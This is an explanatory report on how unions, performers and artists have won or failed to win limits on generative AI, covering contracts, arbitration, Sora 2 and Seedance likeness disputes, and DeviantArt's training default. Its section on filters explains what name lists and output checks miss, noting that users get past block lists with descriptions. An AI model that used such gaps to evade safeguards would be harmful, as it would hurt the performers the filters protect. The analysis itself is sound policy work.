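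- **Audit.** The CLA's separate licence for workplace use of AI lets it inspect a licensee's records up to twice a year, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. A training licence needs at least as much, since an author can test a model for copied passages herself but can't see whether the developer used her book again after the term ended.

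## Bargaining with employers over how models are used

A licence fee goes to whoever owns the work, and most screenwriters and actors don't own theirs. The studio that pays for a script normally holds the copyright. But writers and actors can refuse to work, and since 2023 Hollywood's unions have used that power to win rules on how studios use generative models. The rules are strongest where a union can take a breach to an arbitrator, an outsider whose ruling binds both sides. They are weakest on training data, where the film and television studios have promised discussions but haven't promised to pay.

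### Why unions bargain with deployers

An American union can require only employers to bargain with it, and only over certain subjects. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, which the actors' union wrote for its members after the 2023 strike, explains that federal labour law requires both sides to bargain over anything that affects wages, hours and working conditions. They discuss other subjects only if both agree to. AI falls partly into each group, and the boundary is unclear.

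A developer that employs no actors has no duty to bargain with them. SAG-AFTRA therefore had no employment contract to enforce against OpenAI when the company's video generator, Sora 2, imitated performers. The same limit makes a complete ban on AI less attractive. The union can't control companies it doesn't bargain with, so a studio that promised never to use AI would still have to compete with producers that had made no such promise.

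One way a union can influence training data by bargaining with a studio is to ask for conditions on licences, since the studio owns thousands of scripts and films that a developer might want to license. These conditions don't help if the developer has copied the same films from a pirate site. In 2023 none of the three main Hollywood guilds, for writers, actors and directors, obtained a ban on training. SAG-AFTRA told its members that it could not win a ban in that round and that it might return to the subject if the courts found that training requires consent.

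### What writers won in 2023 and wanted in 2026

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI rules in the contract that ended its 2023 strike. The rules stop a studio from treating a model as a writer. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated draft to fix, it can't pay her the lower fee for a rewrite, and the draft can't reduce her screen credit. The studio must tell her that the material came from AI, and it can't force her to use a program such as ChatGPT. But Fortune (2023) reported that the contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned. Writers kept only the right to argue that such training exploited their work.

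By 2026 the guild was fairly satisfied with those rules and wanted writers to be paid when models are trained on their work. John August, one of its negotiators, argued that writers already receive a share when a studio reuses their work, and that training is another kind of reuse. According to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*, he wanted payment for both the training and what the model then produced from members' work.

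They got neither. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks* reports that the demand stalled quickly. Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI had just collapsed, and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, cited this as evidence that licensing was not yet a real source of income. That is a weak reason to refuse, since the studios would have owed nothing if licensing earned nothing. They probably wanted to avoid setting a precedent before they knew what licences would be worth.

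### A licence for 500 scripts

The guild did obtain a new clause on licences, printed in WGA (2026). Suppose a studio licenses 500 scripts, all written under the guild's contract, to an independent developer for $10 million. The developer will use them to train a chatbot that writes screenplays for anyone who subscribes. The clause then works like this:

1. The studio signs the licence. It doesn't need permission from the guild or the writers.
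2. The studio notifies the guild in writing. The clause sets no deadline, so the developer may already have the scripts.
3. The guild can request a meeting, which the studio must hold, subject to "appropriate confidentiality agreements".
4. The two sides discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

The clause does not require the studio to do more. The studio received $20,000 per script, so if it split the money equally with the writers, as HarperCollins did with its authors, a writer would get $10,000 for each script. It can also offer nothing, and the clause gives an arbitrator no basis for setting a payment. If the studio never sends the notice, the guild can claim a breach, but it first has to find out that the licence exists.

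Small changes to the deal can take it outside the clause altogether.

| Change to the deal | Must the studio notify the guild? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| The developer belongs to the same corporate group as the studio | No, the clause covers only non-affiliated companies |
| The developer builds a private tool for the studio's own staff | No, the system must be open to the public |
| The studio receives no compensation | No |
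| The studio receives free use of the model instead of cash | Arguable, since the clause doesn't define compensation |
| The licence covers the finished films but not the scripts | Arguable |
| The developer copies the scripts without a licence | No |

It is unclear whether the clause covers finished films, because the WGA's summary for members describes it as covering projects based on writers' scripts, while the contract mentions only "literary material". The summary says that the contract's wording prevails.

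If the guild asks, each studio must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss the studio's current and intended uses of generative AI, and the guild can raise private tools there too. These meetings could give the guild useful information for its next negotiation. For the 500 writers, though, the new clause provides only consultation. Their union can argue for payment, but the studio decides whether to pay.

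### A synthetic receptionist

Studios can replace actors more directly, with either a digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of a particular performer, or a synthetic performer that copies nobody in particular. The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Under the 2023 contract, producers had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain before they used a synthetic performer. The 2026 contract also requires them to meet a test.

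The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the test. Producers agree that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. They have to show this value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica. A replica can also survive an explosion or perform an impossible stunt, so danger alone may not justify a synthetic performer. The actor behind the replica has a right to consent and payment.

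Suppose a producer wants a synthetic performer to play a hotel receptionist in two scenes, and a human would cost $3,000. The producer has to notify the union and bargain. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the whole process to take about a month, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. If the producer goes ahead without showing the required value, the union can seek damages from an arbitrator, which may exceed the $3,000.

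The contract does not define "significant additional value". The producer could argue that it spent the $3,000 it saved on a better explosion elsewhere in the film. The union would reply that this is only a saving, which any unpaid performer would bring. The union seems to have the better argument, but no arbitrator has yet had to decide. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reports that critics inside the union consider the test too vague to hold up. Crabtree-Ireland thinks the vagueness will help, because a studio that can't predict the damages will hesitate. That may be true until the first few awards, but if those are low, other producers will know roughly what a breach costs.

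The union had been expected to seek a fixed charge instead, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". A producer would have paid into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because studios were not yet using synthetic performers. For the receptionist, the agreed process may be a stronger deterrent than the charge, since a month's delay can easily cost a production more than $3,000. The charge would probably have been the stronger deterrent for a leading role worth $2 million, where a producer could plan for the delay.

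A producer can also avoid the test by hiring a voice actor. The contract's definition of a synthetic performer excludes any character that a real person voices. The receptionist could therefore have an AI-made face and body and a human voice. The producer would have to give the voice actor union terms but would not have to prove that the artificial body added anything.

### Consent to a digital replica

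The 2026 contract also tightened the rules for digital replicas. It gives replicas made from ordinary footage the same protection as those made by scanning the actor. From July 2027, new productions will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub her into another language, which the earlier contract did not require. If an actor supplies a replica she made independently, the producer must pay at least the daily rate for an actor. A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same duties.

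A consent requirement gives less protection to actors who need the job. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in its answers to members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a scan. The 2026 contract requires the producer to have an "articulable business reason" for the scan, but not to volunteer it. A background actor who refuses may lose the day's work, while a star would probably keep the part.

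Actors got almost the same clause on AI training as writers did. A studio that sells an outside developer a licence to train on actors' performances must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence and any payment.

### Advertisers accepted more than studios

A year earlier, advertisers had accepted a much stronger rule. SAG-AFTRA's (2025) commercials contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which represents advertisers and their agencies, runs to March 2028. According to SAG-AFTRA, the contract bars training AI on performers' data without consent. A notice to members describes the bar as covering SAG-AFTRA performances used to train generative systems.

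SAG-AFTRA's pages differ on who has to consent: one mentions only consent, while another specifies "union consent". If the union decides, an advertiser can't make performers sign away the right to refuse as a condition of being hired. But a performer who wants to sell her recordings for training would need the union's agreement.

The contract also requires advertisers to pay one and a half times the normal session fee when they use a replica to generate a performance, plus the usual fees for showing the commercial. Using a replica therefore doesn't save them money on the session fee. Producers normally need to give 48 hours' notice before creating or using a replica, according to the Joint Policy Committee (2025). They may also ask a performer to consent to replica performances in commercials she has not yet been hired for.

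Under one rule, a producer must employ 45 registered extras on a commercial in a day before it can fill the rest of the crowd with people outside the register. Replicas don't count towards the 45, so a producer can't meet the minimum by scanning ten people and copying them.

Advertisers may have found it easier to give up training because they don't depend on old commercials for income, whereas a film library is one of a studio's main assets. The bar still doesn't bind a developer that has no contract with the union and collects the commercials from a video site.

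Video-game performers had to strike for longer, mainly over AI, and by spring 2025 they had been on strike for more than nine months. The union let producers keep working if they accepted interim terms that included AI protections, and the producers of over 195 games did so under these terms or a separate agreement for low-budget games. This kept some members in work and showed that some producers could accept the terms. Members ratified a final contract with the large game companies in July 2025. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

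Directors won the most control over the work itself. Their 2026 contract gives a director control over any AI-generated footage for a project, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. While negotiating a director's employment, a studio must also tell her how it plans to use AI, which gives her a chance to turn down the job. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) announced to its members that it had renewed its 2023 rule requiring a person to do their work. The studios will also pay to train directors to use AI.

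*DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reports that studios agreed to bargain over any pay due to directors from licences for AI training, and describes this as consistent with the other guilds' terms. If the wording matches the writers' clause, "bargain" is too strong, because that clause requires only a discussion.

| Contract | Training on members' work | Use of AI in productions | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
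| Writers, 2026 | Notice of some paid licences, and a meeting | AI can't count as a writer; no forced use | May 2030 |
| Actors in film and television, 2026 | Notice of some paid licences, and a meeting | Consent for most replica uses; value test for synthetic performers | June 2030 |
| Actors in commercials, 2025 | Barred without consent | Consent, and a higher session fee for replicas | March 2028 |
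| Directors, 2026 | A meeting about licences | Director controls AI footage; a person must do the director's job | June 2030 |

### The Politico arbitration

Journalists have already taken a dispute over an AI clause to arbitration. Reporters at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. It required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect the reporters' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

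Management launched two tools without giving that notice, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate to the homepage without human editing. The other, Report-Builder, let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' articles. Both produced factual errors, and nobody at Politico edited the reports before subscribers received them.

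The arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025, finding that Politico had broken its duties on notice, bargaining and human oversight. He also judged that AI, as Politico had used it, could not match the accuracy and reliability of human work. That judgment concerned tools from 2024, so it might not apply to a more accurate tool. The duty to give notice applies however accurate the tool is, so that part of the ruling should be more useful to other unions.

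The ruling did not settle the remedy, and the two sides negotiated for months. In May 2026 Politico agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. The union had filed its first grievances 21 months earlier, in August 2024. By the time of the agreement, the convention and the debate were long over, so the remedy for the live summaries could only prevent a repeat.

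These accounts come from the winning side, but Politico's leaders did not dispute the outcome. Press Gazette reported that they respected the decision but insisted that "we must adapt quickly". The journalists obtained a promise, an outsider confirmed that management had broken it, and management withdrew the products. Few of the demands described so far have achieved as much.

### A works council in Hamburg

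German employees can have rights over new technology without a union contract, because they may elect a works council to represent everyone at their workplace. By law, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can therefore block the technology until the board rules, which is more power than most American professionals have.

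In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court ruled that the right did not cover the use of ChatGPT at a medical technology company. The company had allowed staff to use ChatGPT in their browsers, through private accounts, and had published guidelines for doing so. The works council asked the court to stop this until the company had negotiated. The court refused, reasoning that the company couldn't see what employees typed into their private accounts and so had not introduced a way of monitoring them. It also found that the guidelines concerned how people did their jobs, which the employer could decide alone.

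The result might well have been different with a company account that recorded each employee's requests. But the council's strongest right applies only where there is surveillance, while engineers or translators may worry more about bad output or losing their jobs. The Politico clause covered both concerns because the journalists had negotiated it to address them.

### Have employers kept to the rules?

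The writers' rules have been in force since September 2023, and the guild believes studios have followed them. Written By, the guild's magazine, reported in 2025 that the guild had met with every major studio and seen no evidence that any of them were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to AI-generated material. August told an interviewer in early 2026 that the protections had "held up".

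A union has some reason to praise a contract it negotiated, but also to publicise breaches, especially before new talks. The harder problem is that breaches can be difficult to detect. A studio executive could ask a chatbot for a story outline, retype it and hand it to a writer as her own idea. The contract would require her to disclose this, but the writer would have little chance of noticing if she didn't. The guild's findings are therefore decent evidence against large, organised use of AI-written scripts, but much weaker evidence about private use by individuals.

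There is almost nothing to check yet for synthetic performers, which the studios described as hypothetical during the 2026 talks. If few appear in the next year, the value test may be working, the technology may not be good enough, or studios may fear that audiences will object.

### Jobs since 2023

Writers have lost a lot of work since they won their AI rules. TheWrap reports that 1,319 television writing jobs covered by the guild's contract disappeared between 2023 and 2024. The available evidence points to causes other than a failure of the AI clauses. Studios have been making fewer films and programmes and moving production overseas, according to ArcaMax. The guild blamed a contraction in the industry for the strain on its health fund, and it was not finding AI-written scripts in the same period.

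The loss is therefore weak evidence for or against the AI clauses. They may have prevented further cuts, but showing that would require comparing these writers with similar writers who had no such protection. AI could also reduce employment in ways the clauses don't cover, for example if viewers switch from television to AI-generated video, or if a writer who chooses to use AI finishes in half the time.

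The AI clauses were not designed to guarantee a number of jobs. A studio that orders four series instead of eight can follow every AI rule and still hire half as many writers. Other parts of the contracts address staffing more directly. In 2026 the writers extended a rule that certain series must employ two writers during production, in addition to the showrunner. The directors limited how many episodes actors and other non-directors may direct in a season. A union worried mainly about employment may gain more from staffing rules like these, which apply whether AI or a tighter budget threatens jobs.

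### What four years of peace bought

Film and television contracts usually last three years. In 2026 the studios' main demand was a fourth year, and all three guilds accepted it. RedShark News points out that the actors now can't strike over AI until 2030. That is one year later than a normal contract would have allowed.

In the same negotiation, the writers also won money for their health fund, which was running down. The contract should bring the fund at least $321 million over four years. About $280 million of this is new money from employers, or $70 million a year. When the guild last sought extra money for the fund, in 2017, it won an estimated $66 million over three years, or $22 million a year. Members will pay more too. A single writer who paid no monthly premium will pay $75 a month from 2027.

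In TheWrap's account of the talks, the studios offered a large health contribution and hoped for a longer contract in return. That is a narrower trade than the one RedShark News suggests, in which the writers gave up AI enforcement for the health money. The guild had decided that most of its AI rules did not need changing. It gave up on payment for training, but with the Disney deal gone and the courts undecided, it is not clear that a strike would have won much. The extra year therefore looks like a reasonable concession by the writers.

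The bargain is riskier for actors. They gained a merged pension plan, annual raises of 3% and higher employer contributions, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. But their main AI protection depends on three words that no arbitrator has interpreted. If an arbitrator sets a low bar in 2027, producers could rely on that ruling for three years while synthetic performers improve, and the union could not strike to change it. Turnout in the ratification vote was so low that the result gives little idea of how many members knowingly accepted that risk.

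The union can still bargain each time a producer proposes a synthetic performer, and entertainment lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman expects those discussions to lay the groundwork for more concrete rules in the next contract. The actors also protected some of their future leverage, because producers can't use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires her consent and she could have refused to work. But synthetic performers aren't copies of any union member, so by 2030 a studio may be able to use them to keep filming during a strike.

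## Getting a company to change what a released model produces

OpenAI launched Sora 2 in autumn 2025. Within three weeks, it had publicly expressed regret for unauthorised clips of an actor and assured SAG-AFTRA of stronger controls, although the union had no contract it could enforce against the company. Professionals have won several changes like this one, often in days or weeks, because a company can block a result without retraining its model, but they have seldom learned how well the block works.

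### How a company blocks a person, character or style

Companies usually combine several controls. Some act before the model produces anything and others inspect the result.

| Control | How it works | What it tends to miss | What it may wrongly affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name list | Rejects requests that contain a listed name | Descriptions, nicknames, misspellings | Other people with the same name |
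| Request check | A second model judges what the user wants | Descriptions it doesn't connect with anyone | Parody, news and other lawful uses |
| Request rewriting | Software swaps a protected subject for a generic one | Details that still suggest the original | Lawful requests, which return something the user didn't ask for |
| Face or voice matching | Software measures how close a result is to a stored sample | Anyone with no sample on file | Lookalikes and soundalikes |
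| Check on results | A model inspects the finished picture, or a video's frames and speech | Partial or stylised likenesses | Harmless results that resemble protected ones |

Every control can miss a forbidden result or block a lawful one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a video service receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them ask for a performer who hasn't consented. A filter that catches 98% of these and passes 98% of everything else will miss 20 forbidden requests and block 19,980 lawful ones. If the company loosens the filter until it blocks only 0.2% of lawful requests, or about 2,000, it might catch only 80% of the forbidden ones and let 200 through. Misses harm performers and wrongful blocks harm users, so a company that hears from only one group will probably set the filter badly for the other.

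Those rates are realistic for some kinds of content. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's checks stopped 98.4% of sexual content that used someone's likeness and allowed 97.6% of harmless material in the same category. For violence, the figures were 95.1% and 97%. Testers had written the prompts to defeat the filters, so ordinary use might produce fewer misses. OpenAI published no such figures for an actor's likeness in an otherwise harmless video or for copyrighted characters, the two things Hollywood soon complained about.

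A fair test of a filter has to include requests that the filter should allow. *InGuard* (2026) does this for image generators, measuring how many requests for five controlled characters a filter catches and how often it wrongly flags pictures of other characters. Wrongful blocks can be hard to define, however. One of the five characters is Snow White. Disney owns its version of her, but anyone may draw the heroine of the old fairy tale. The test treats any request that names her as controlled, so it would count blocking a lawful drawing of the fairy-tale character as a success.

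A developer can also block a request and still return an image. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) points out that a generator could avoid all infringement by returning random noise, but that would be useless. It describes earlier work in which rewriting the request reduced copying, and worked best when the developer also steered the model away from listed features during generation. A user who asks for Mario might then get a different plumber character.

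### Three weeks of Sora 2

Before the launch, OpenAI told studios that it planned to let Sora use their characters until they opted out, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. But it promised that Sora would not show recognisable public figures without permission.

OpenAI released the app by invitation on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) told users that they alone decided who could use their likeness, and that they could withdraw permission at any time. The company also promised to block depictions of public figures who had not opted in, and music that imitated living artists. Users quickly filled the app with characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Some also managed to generate videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not agreed to it.

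On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised rights holders "more granular control" over characters, in a post that Cartoon Brew reprinted in full. It would resemble the opt-in for likeness and let owners specify how people could use a character, "including not at all". He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used. He said both changes would come "soon" but gave no date, and warned that some forbidden videos would still get through.

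The following week two large talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, opted their clients out, even though actors were supposed to be excluded unless they opted in. This suggests that the agencies didn't trust the default. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul, by contrast, let users put him in their videos.

By 17 October OpenAI had also paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr., after his daughter Bernice King objected to how users portrayed him. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reports that representatives of other public figures could now ask for the same exclusion. OpenAI maintained that depicting historical figures involved free speech interests. It wasn't clear whom the company would count as a historical figure, or whether every family would have to apply separately.

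On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, his union and the talent agencies (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI expressed regret for the Cranston videos and committed to answer complaints "expeditiously". The parties announced that OpenAI had "strengthened guardrails" on voice and likeness. They all endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed American law against unauthorised digital replicas.

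| Subject | Policy at launch | What changed in October | What OpenAI left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living performers | Opt-in | Stronger blocking | How much stronger, and how fast it would answer complaints |
| Characters | Opt-out | A promise of control similar to opt-in | The starting date, the limits and the payment |
| Dead public figures | Users could generate at least some | King paused; representatives could object | Who counted as historical |

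OpenAI already had a rule on likeness and had failed to enforce it, so Cranston and the union didn't win a new one. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* describes a commitment to keep working with the union and agencies on the controls, which was new and could have been valuable. But the joint statement included no miss rate or test, so an actor less famous than Cranston couldn't tell whether the fix covered her too. The studios won more on paper, because Altman promised to change the default for characters.

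### What later tests found

The best public comparison of such controls covers images, not video. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 image generators, including two of OpenAI's (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). They sent each generator 1,809 requests covering 201 celebrities, characters and company logos. Some requests named the subject, while others only described its appearance in keywords or sentences.

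All 11 commercial services refused some requests, from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan. The three models that the researchers downloaded and ran themselves refused nothing. For most of the 14 systems, 30% to 45% of requests produced something recognisable.

Whether a request named its subject made a large difference. Two Amazon models and one from the video company Runway refused about 80% of the requests that contained a name. Nearly all the named requests they accepted were for logos, so they blocked almost every named person and character. When requests only described the subject, the 14 models refused 7% to 8% on average, and 27% to 28% of the requests produced a recognisable result.

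A low refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model copies someone easily. Hoag and colleagues illustrate this with 56 requests for each of three subjects, spread across all the models:

| Subject | Refused | Recognisable result | Picture of something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 | 18 |
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

The models rarely refused to draw Craig, but they often drew a man who didn't look like him. Wonder Woman's costume is easier to describe than an actor's face. Some of the apparent protection for actors may come from the models' limited skill, and it could disappear as the models improve.

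The percentages of recognisable results are probably somewhat too high. On a separate set of labelled images, the vision model that judged the pictures gave the right yes-or-no answer only 67.7% of the time, and it tended to report protected material where there was none. The researchers also work for Sony, which owns many characters and recordings. Every request concerned a protected subject, so the test can't show how many ordinary requests Titan blocks to reach 50%.

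OpenAI loosened one of Sora's own controls in the same month. At launch it had restricted uploads of photographs of real people. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, users could now upload them if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to the resulting videos and kept its block on public figures. But a check for public figures might not recognise a little-known actor, whose protection now depended largely on users being honest about consent.

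### Sora closes, and Cranston appears elsewhere

OpenAI announced the next day that it would discontinue Sora. It cited a narrower focus and the demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that Sora was using a significant amount of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The Next Web (2026) reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January. The app closed on 26 April, and the deadline for software that relied on the model was 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The protests may have made Sora less attractive to keep, but these accounts do not show that the protests ended it.

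When OpenAI shut down Sora, it also ended the most promising partnership to come out of the dispute. Disney had agreed to license its characters for fan-made videos, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* reports that these were due to start in early 2026.

Sora may return under another owner. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive. The start-up would sell Sora as a tool for film-makers. The two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's parameters. The start-up did not exist when OpenAI and the union issued their statement, so performers would need to ask it for the same commitments.

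In February 2026, users of another company's model, ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0, made clips of Cranston as his *Breaking Bad* character, according to ACS's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood*. Someone used a two-line prompt to make a more famous clip, of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The Motion Picture Association, which represents Disney, Netflix and other studios, demanded that the service stop immediately. SAG-AFTRA also condemned it, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, according to LexisNexis.

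This dispute took six months instead of three weeks. ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding with the studios' association in August 2026 (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*). According to WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, Deadline reported research that found the next version, Seedance 2.5, blocked Hollywood characters and stars. That is better evidence than a promise because somebody tested the model. But WorldPing's summary doesn't give the number of requests or the share blocked, so it doesn't show whether users can still get characters by describing them.

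### DeviantArt's reversal in 2022

DeviantArt, a large site where artists show and sell their work, changed its AI policy after a backlash from members who had no film stars or studios supporting them. In November 2022 the site introduced an image generator called DreamUp and left members' work available for AI training unless they objected. Artnet News' *DeviantArt's New A.I. Generator Angers Artists* reports that the site changed its terms within hours of the backlash. Within two days it had made "no training" the default for everyone.

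DeviantArt reversed the setting quickly and completely, but this had little effect on DreamUp. The generator was an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from web images, including work on DeviantArt. The new default only added the site's no-training tags to members' pictures, and *Creatives Fight Back* noted at the time that it was unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored them.

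DeviantArt's controls on outputs gave artists more of a say. An artist could fill in a form to add her name, her aliases and the titles of her works to a list of blocked phrases. Members could report pictures that seemed to imitate someone's style, and in unclear cases the site would ask the artist concerned to judge. Few companies have let the affected person decide such cases. The arrangement would be hard to run for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and an artist might see her own influence where others wouldn't.

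Many artists held back work from DeviantArt anyway. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, collected the posting histories of artists whose work the site had featured on its front pages. Her main comparison covered 4,388 digital artists and 559 makers of crafts such as jewellery and dolls, none of whom labelled their work as AI-generated. Image generators threaten digital artists more directly than craft makers. A general decline of the site could have reduced posting in both groups, so Lin measured how much more posting fell among the digital artists.

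Digital artists posted 21% fewer works than expected from the craft makers' trend. They had averaged 1.43 works a month each, so the drop was roughly one work per artist every three months. Among 1,467 artists who also used Instagram, the relative fall was 24% on DeviantArt, with no statistically clear fall on Instagram. These artists seem to have kept making pictures but stopped showing some on DeviantArt.

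The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Lin's (2025) alternative calculations, presented under the same title, give falls of 10% to 19%, and one of them is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The real loss may also have been larger, because the data leave out artists who had deleted their accounts before Lin collected it. Lin found no sign that artists were holding back only their best work. Artists who used AI posted 55% to 60% more.

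The study can't separate anger about the default from anger about the generator, since both arrived together, but reversing the default after two days didn't bring posting back to normal. Lin cites similar research on LOFTER, a Chinese art platform, where artists' posting fell by 40% to 50% after the platform introduced a generator and did not recover after it removed the tool. Lost viewers and direct competition may explain part of the fall elsewhere. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found that illustrators on a major site for anime and manga art posted less after an AI launch, and links the drop to both. Lin found no clear loss of attention on DeviantArt.

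### Refusing to imitate living artists

Copyright generally doesn't cover style, but some companies have agreed to refuse certain requests to imitate it. In 2023, OpenAI announced that DALL-E 3 would decline to imitate living artists. In March 2025, users of its newer image generator posted large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. After a backlash, engineers blocked the styles of living artists, and OpenAI also applied the block to Sora 2, according to eWeek's sources. The demonstration of Sora 2 still included the Ghibli style.

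Blocking an individual's name while allowing a studio's style leaves a large gap. Hayao Miyazaki is alive, but a user who wants a picture like his can name Studio Ghibli, which he co-founded. An illustrator who works alone is better protected because her style may have no other name, but the company can block her name only if it knows she exists.

A rule for living artists also stops applying when the artist dies. The Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in October 2022, and within a day a former game developer released a model trained to imitate him. The developer called it a homage, but many artists were furious. A refusal on OpenAI's servers would not have stopped that model anyway. The test by Hoag and colleagues did not cover artistic style, so illustrators can't use it to judge how well these refusals work.

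### ArtStation's refusal

A month after the DeviantArt reversal, artists on its competitor ArtStation asked that site to ban AI-generated images. Lin reports that ArtStation declined in December 2022. Its members had much the same standing as DeviantArt's, since both groups supplied the pictures that made the sites worth visiting, but their request was harder to carry out. DeviantArt only had to change a setting, while ArtStation would have had to detect AI-generated uploads, settle disputes over mistakes and turn away members who wanted to post AI images.

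OpenAI faced a similarly expensive demand during the Sora dispute. On 27 October 2025, CODA, a Japanese body whose members include publishers and animation companies, asked it not to train on their works without permission. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがSora 2を権利者のオプトアウト方式で公開し日本のコンテンツ業界団体CODAから無許諾学習の停止を求められた*, an entry on a Japanese site that tracks such disputes, lists the matter as unresolved.

### What the successful complaints had in common

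Another objection succeeded in May 2024, when OpenAI paused "Sky", a ChatGPT voice, after the actress Scarlett Johansson said it sounded like her. SAG-AFTRA thanked her for speaking out. OpenAI maintained that another actress had recorded Sky in her own natural voice. If so, the company withdrew one performer's lawful work to satisfy a more famous performer, which is the kind of error a voice-matching filter would also make.

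| Complaint | Famous complainant | Legal risk to the company | Partner the company wanted | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sky" voice | Yes | Some | Possibly | Switch off one voice | Voice paused |
| Performers in Sora 2 | Yes | Some | Yes | Stronger filter | Filter changed, effect unmeasured |
| Characters in Sora 2 | Yes | High | Yes | Filter and permissions | New default promised |
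| Seedance | Yes | High | Probably | Stronger filter | Agreement, and reported blocking |
| DeviantArt default | No | Unclear | Its own members | Change a setting | Reversed in two days |
| ArtStation ban | No | Low | Its own members | Police every upload | Refused |
| CODA and training | Well-known companies | Disputed | Probably | Change the training data | Unresolved |

Fame clearly helps. Cranston could reach his union's leaders and two of the largest agencies in Hollywood, and newspapers covered his complaint. But DeviantArt's members succeeded without being famous. They could stop supplying pictures, and many did.

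Legal risk probably explains why studios got a promise about characters faster than illustrators have got a similar one about style. It can't be the only reason, because OpenAI also refuses to imitate living artists, where its legal risk is lower. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. It hoped to sell Hollywood on Sora and later signed Disney, so a public quarrel with the agencies could have lost it business. ByteDance had less to lose at first, when Seedance 2.0 was available only as a limited test in China, and it moved more slowly.

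The cost of the remedy fits the outcomes best. Every company that agreed to a change could make it without retraining a model, and the two demands that were expensive to meet failed. Seven cases can't prove this, especially since the press reports on Cranston's complaint and not on the hundreds of unknown artists who may have written to the same company and heard nothing.

DeviantArt is therefore the more useful precedent for an association of illustrators with no celebrity member. The association should probably start with a platform that depends on its members' work and ask for something an engineer can do in a week, such as adding members' names to an existing block list, even though users could still get past the list by using descriptions instead of names.

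## Having practitioners define good and bad answers

A developer can use a block list to stop an image generator from responding to an illustrator's name, but teaching a chatbot how to answer someone who hears voices requires people who know what a good answer looks like. Doctors, lawyers and comedians have judged models' answers for developers or researchers. Of these, the clinicians who worked with OpenAI have the strongest claim to having changed a widely used model. But practitioners often disagree about what a good answer is, and the company usually picks the questions and decides what to do with the judgments.

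### From a question to a scoring sheet

A full version of the procedure has six steps:

1. An organiser collects questions that people really ask, including some that leave out important facts.
2. Several practitioners answer each question, or judge a model's answers, without seeing one another's work.
3. They write down their reasons, so that others can apply the same judgment to new questions.
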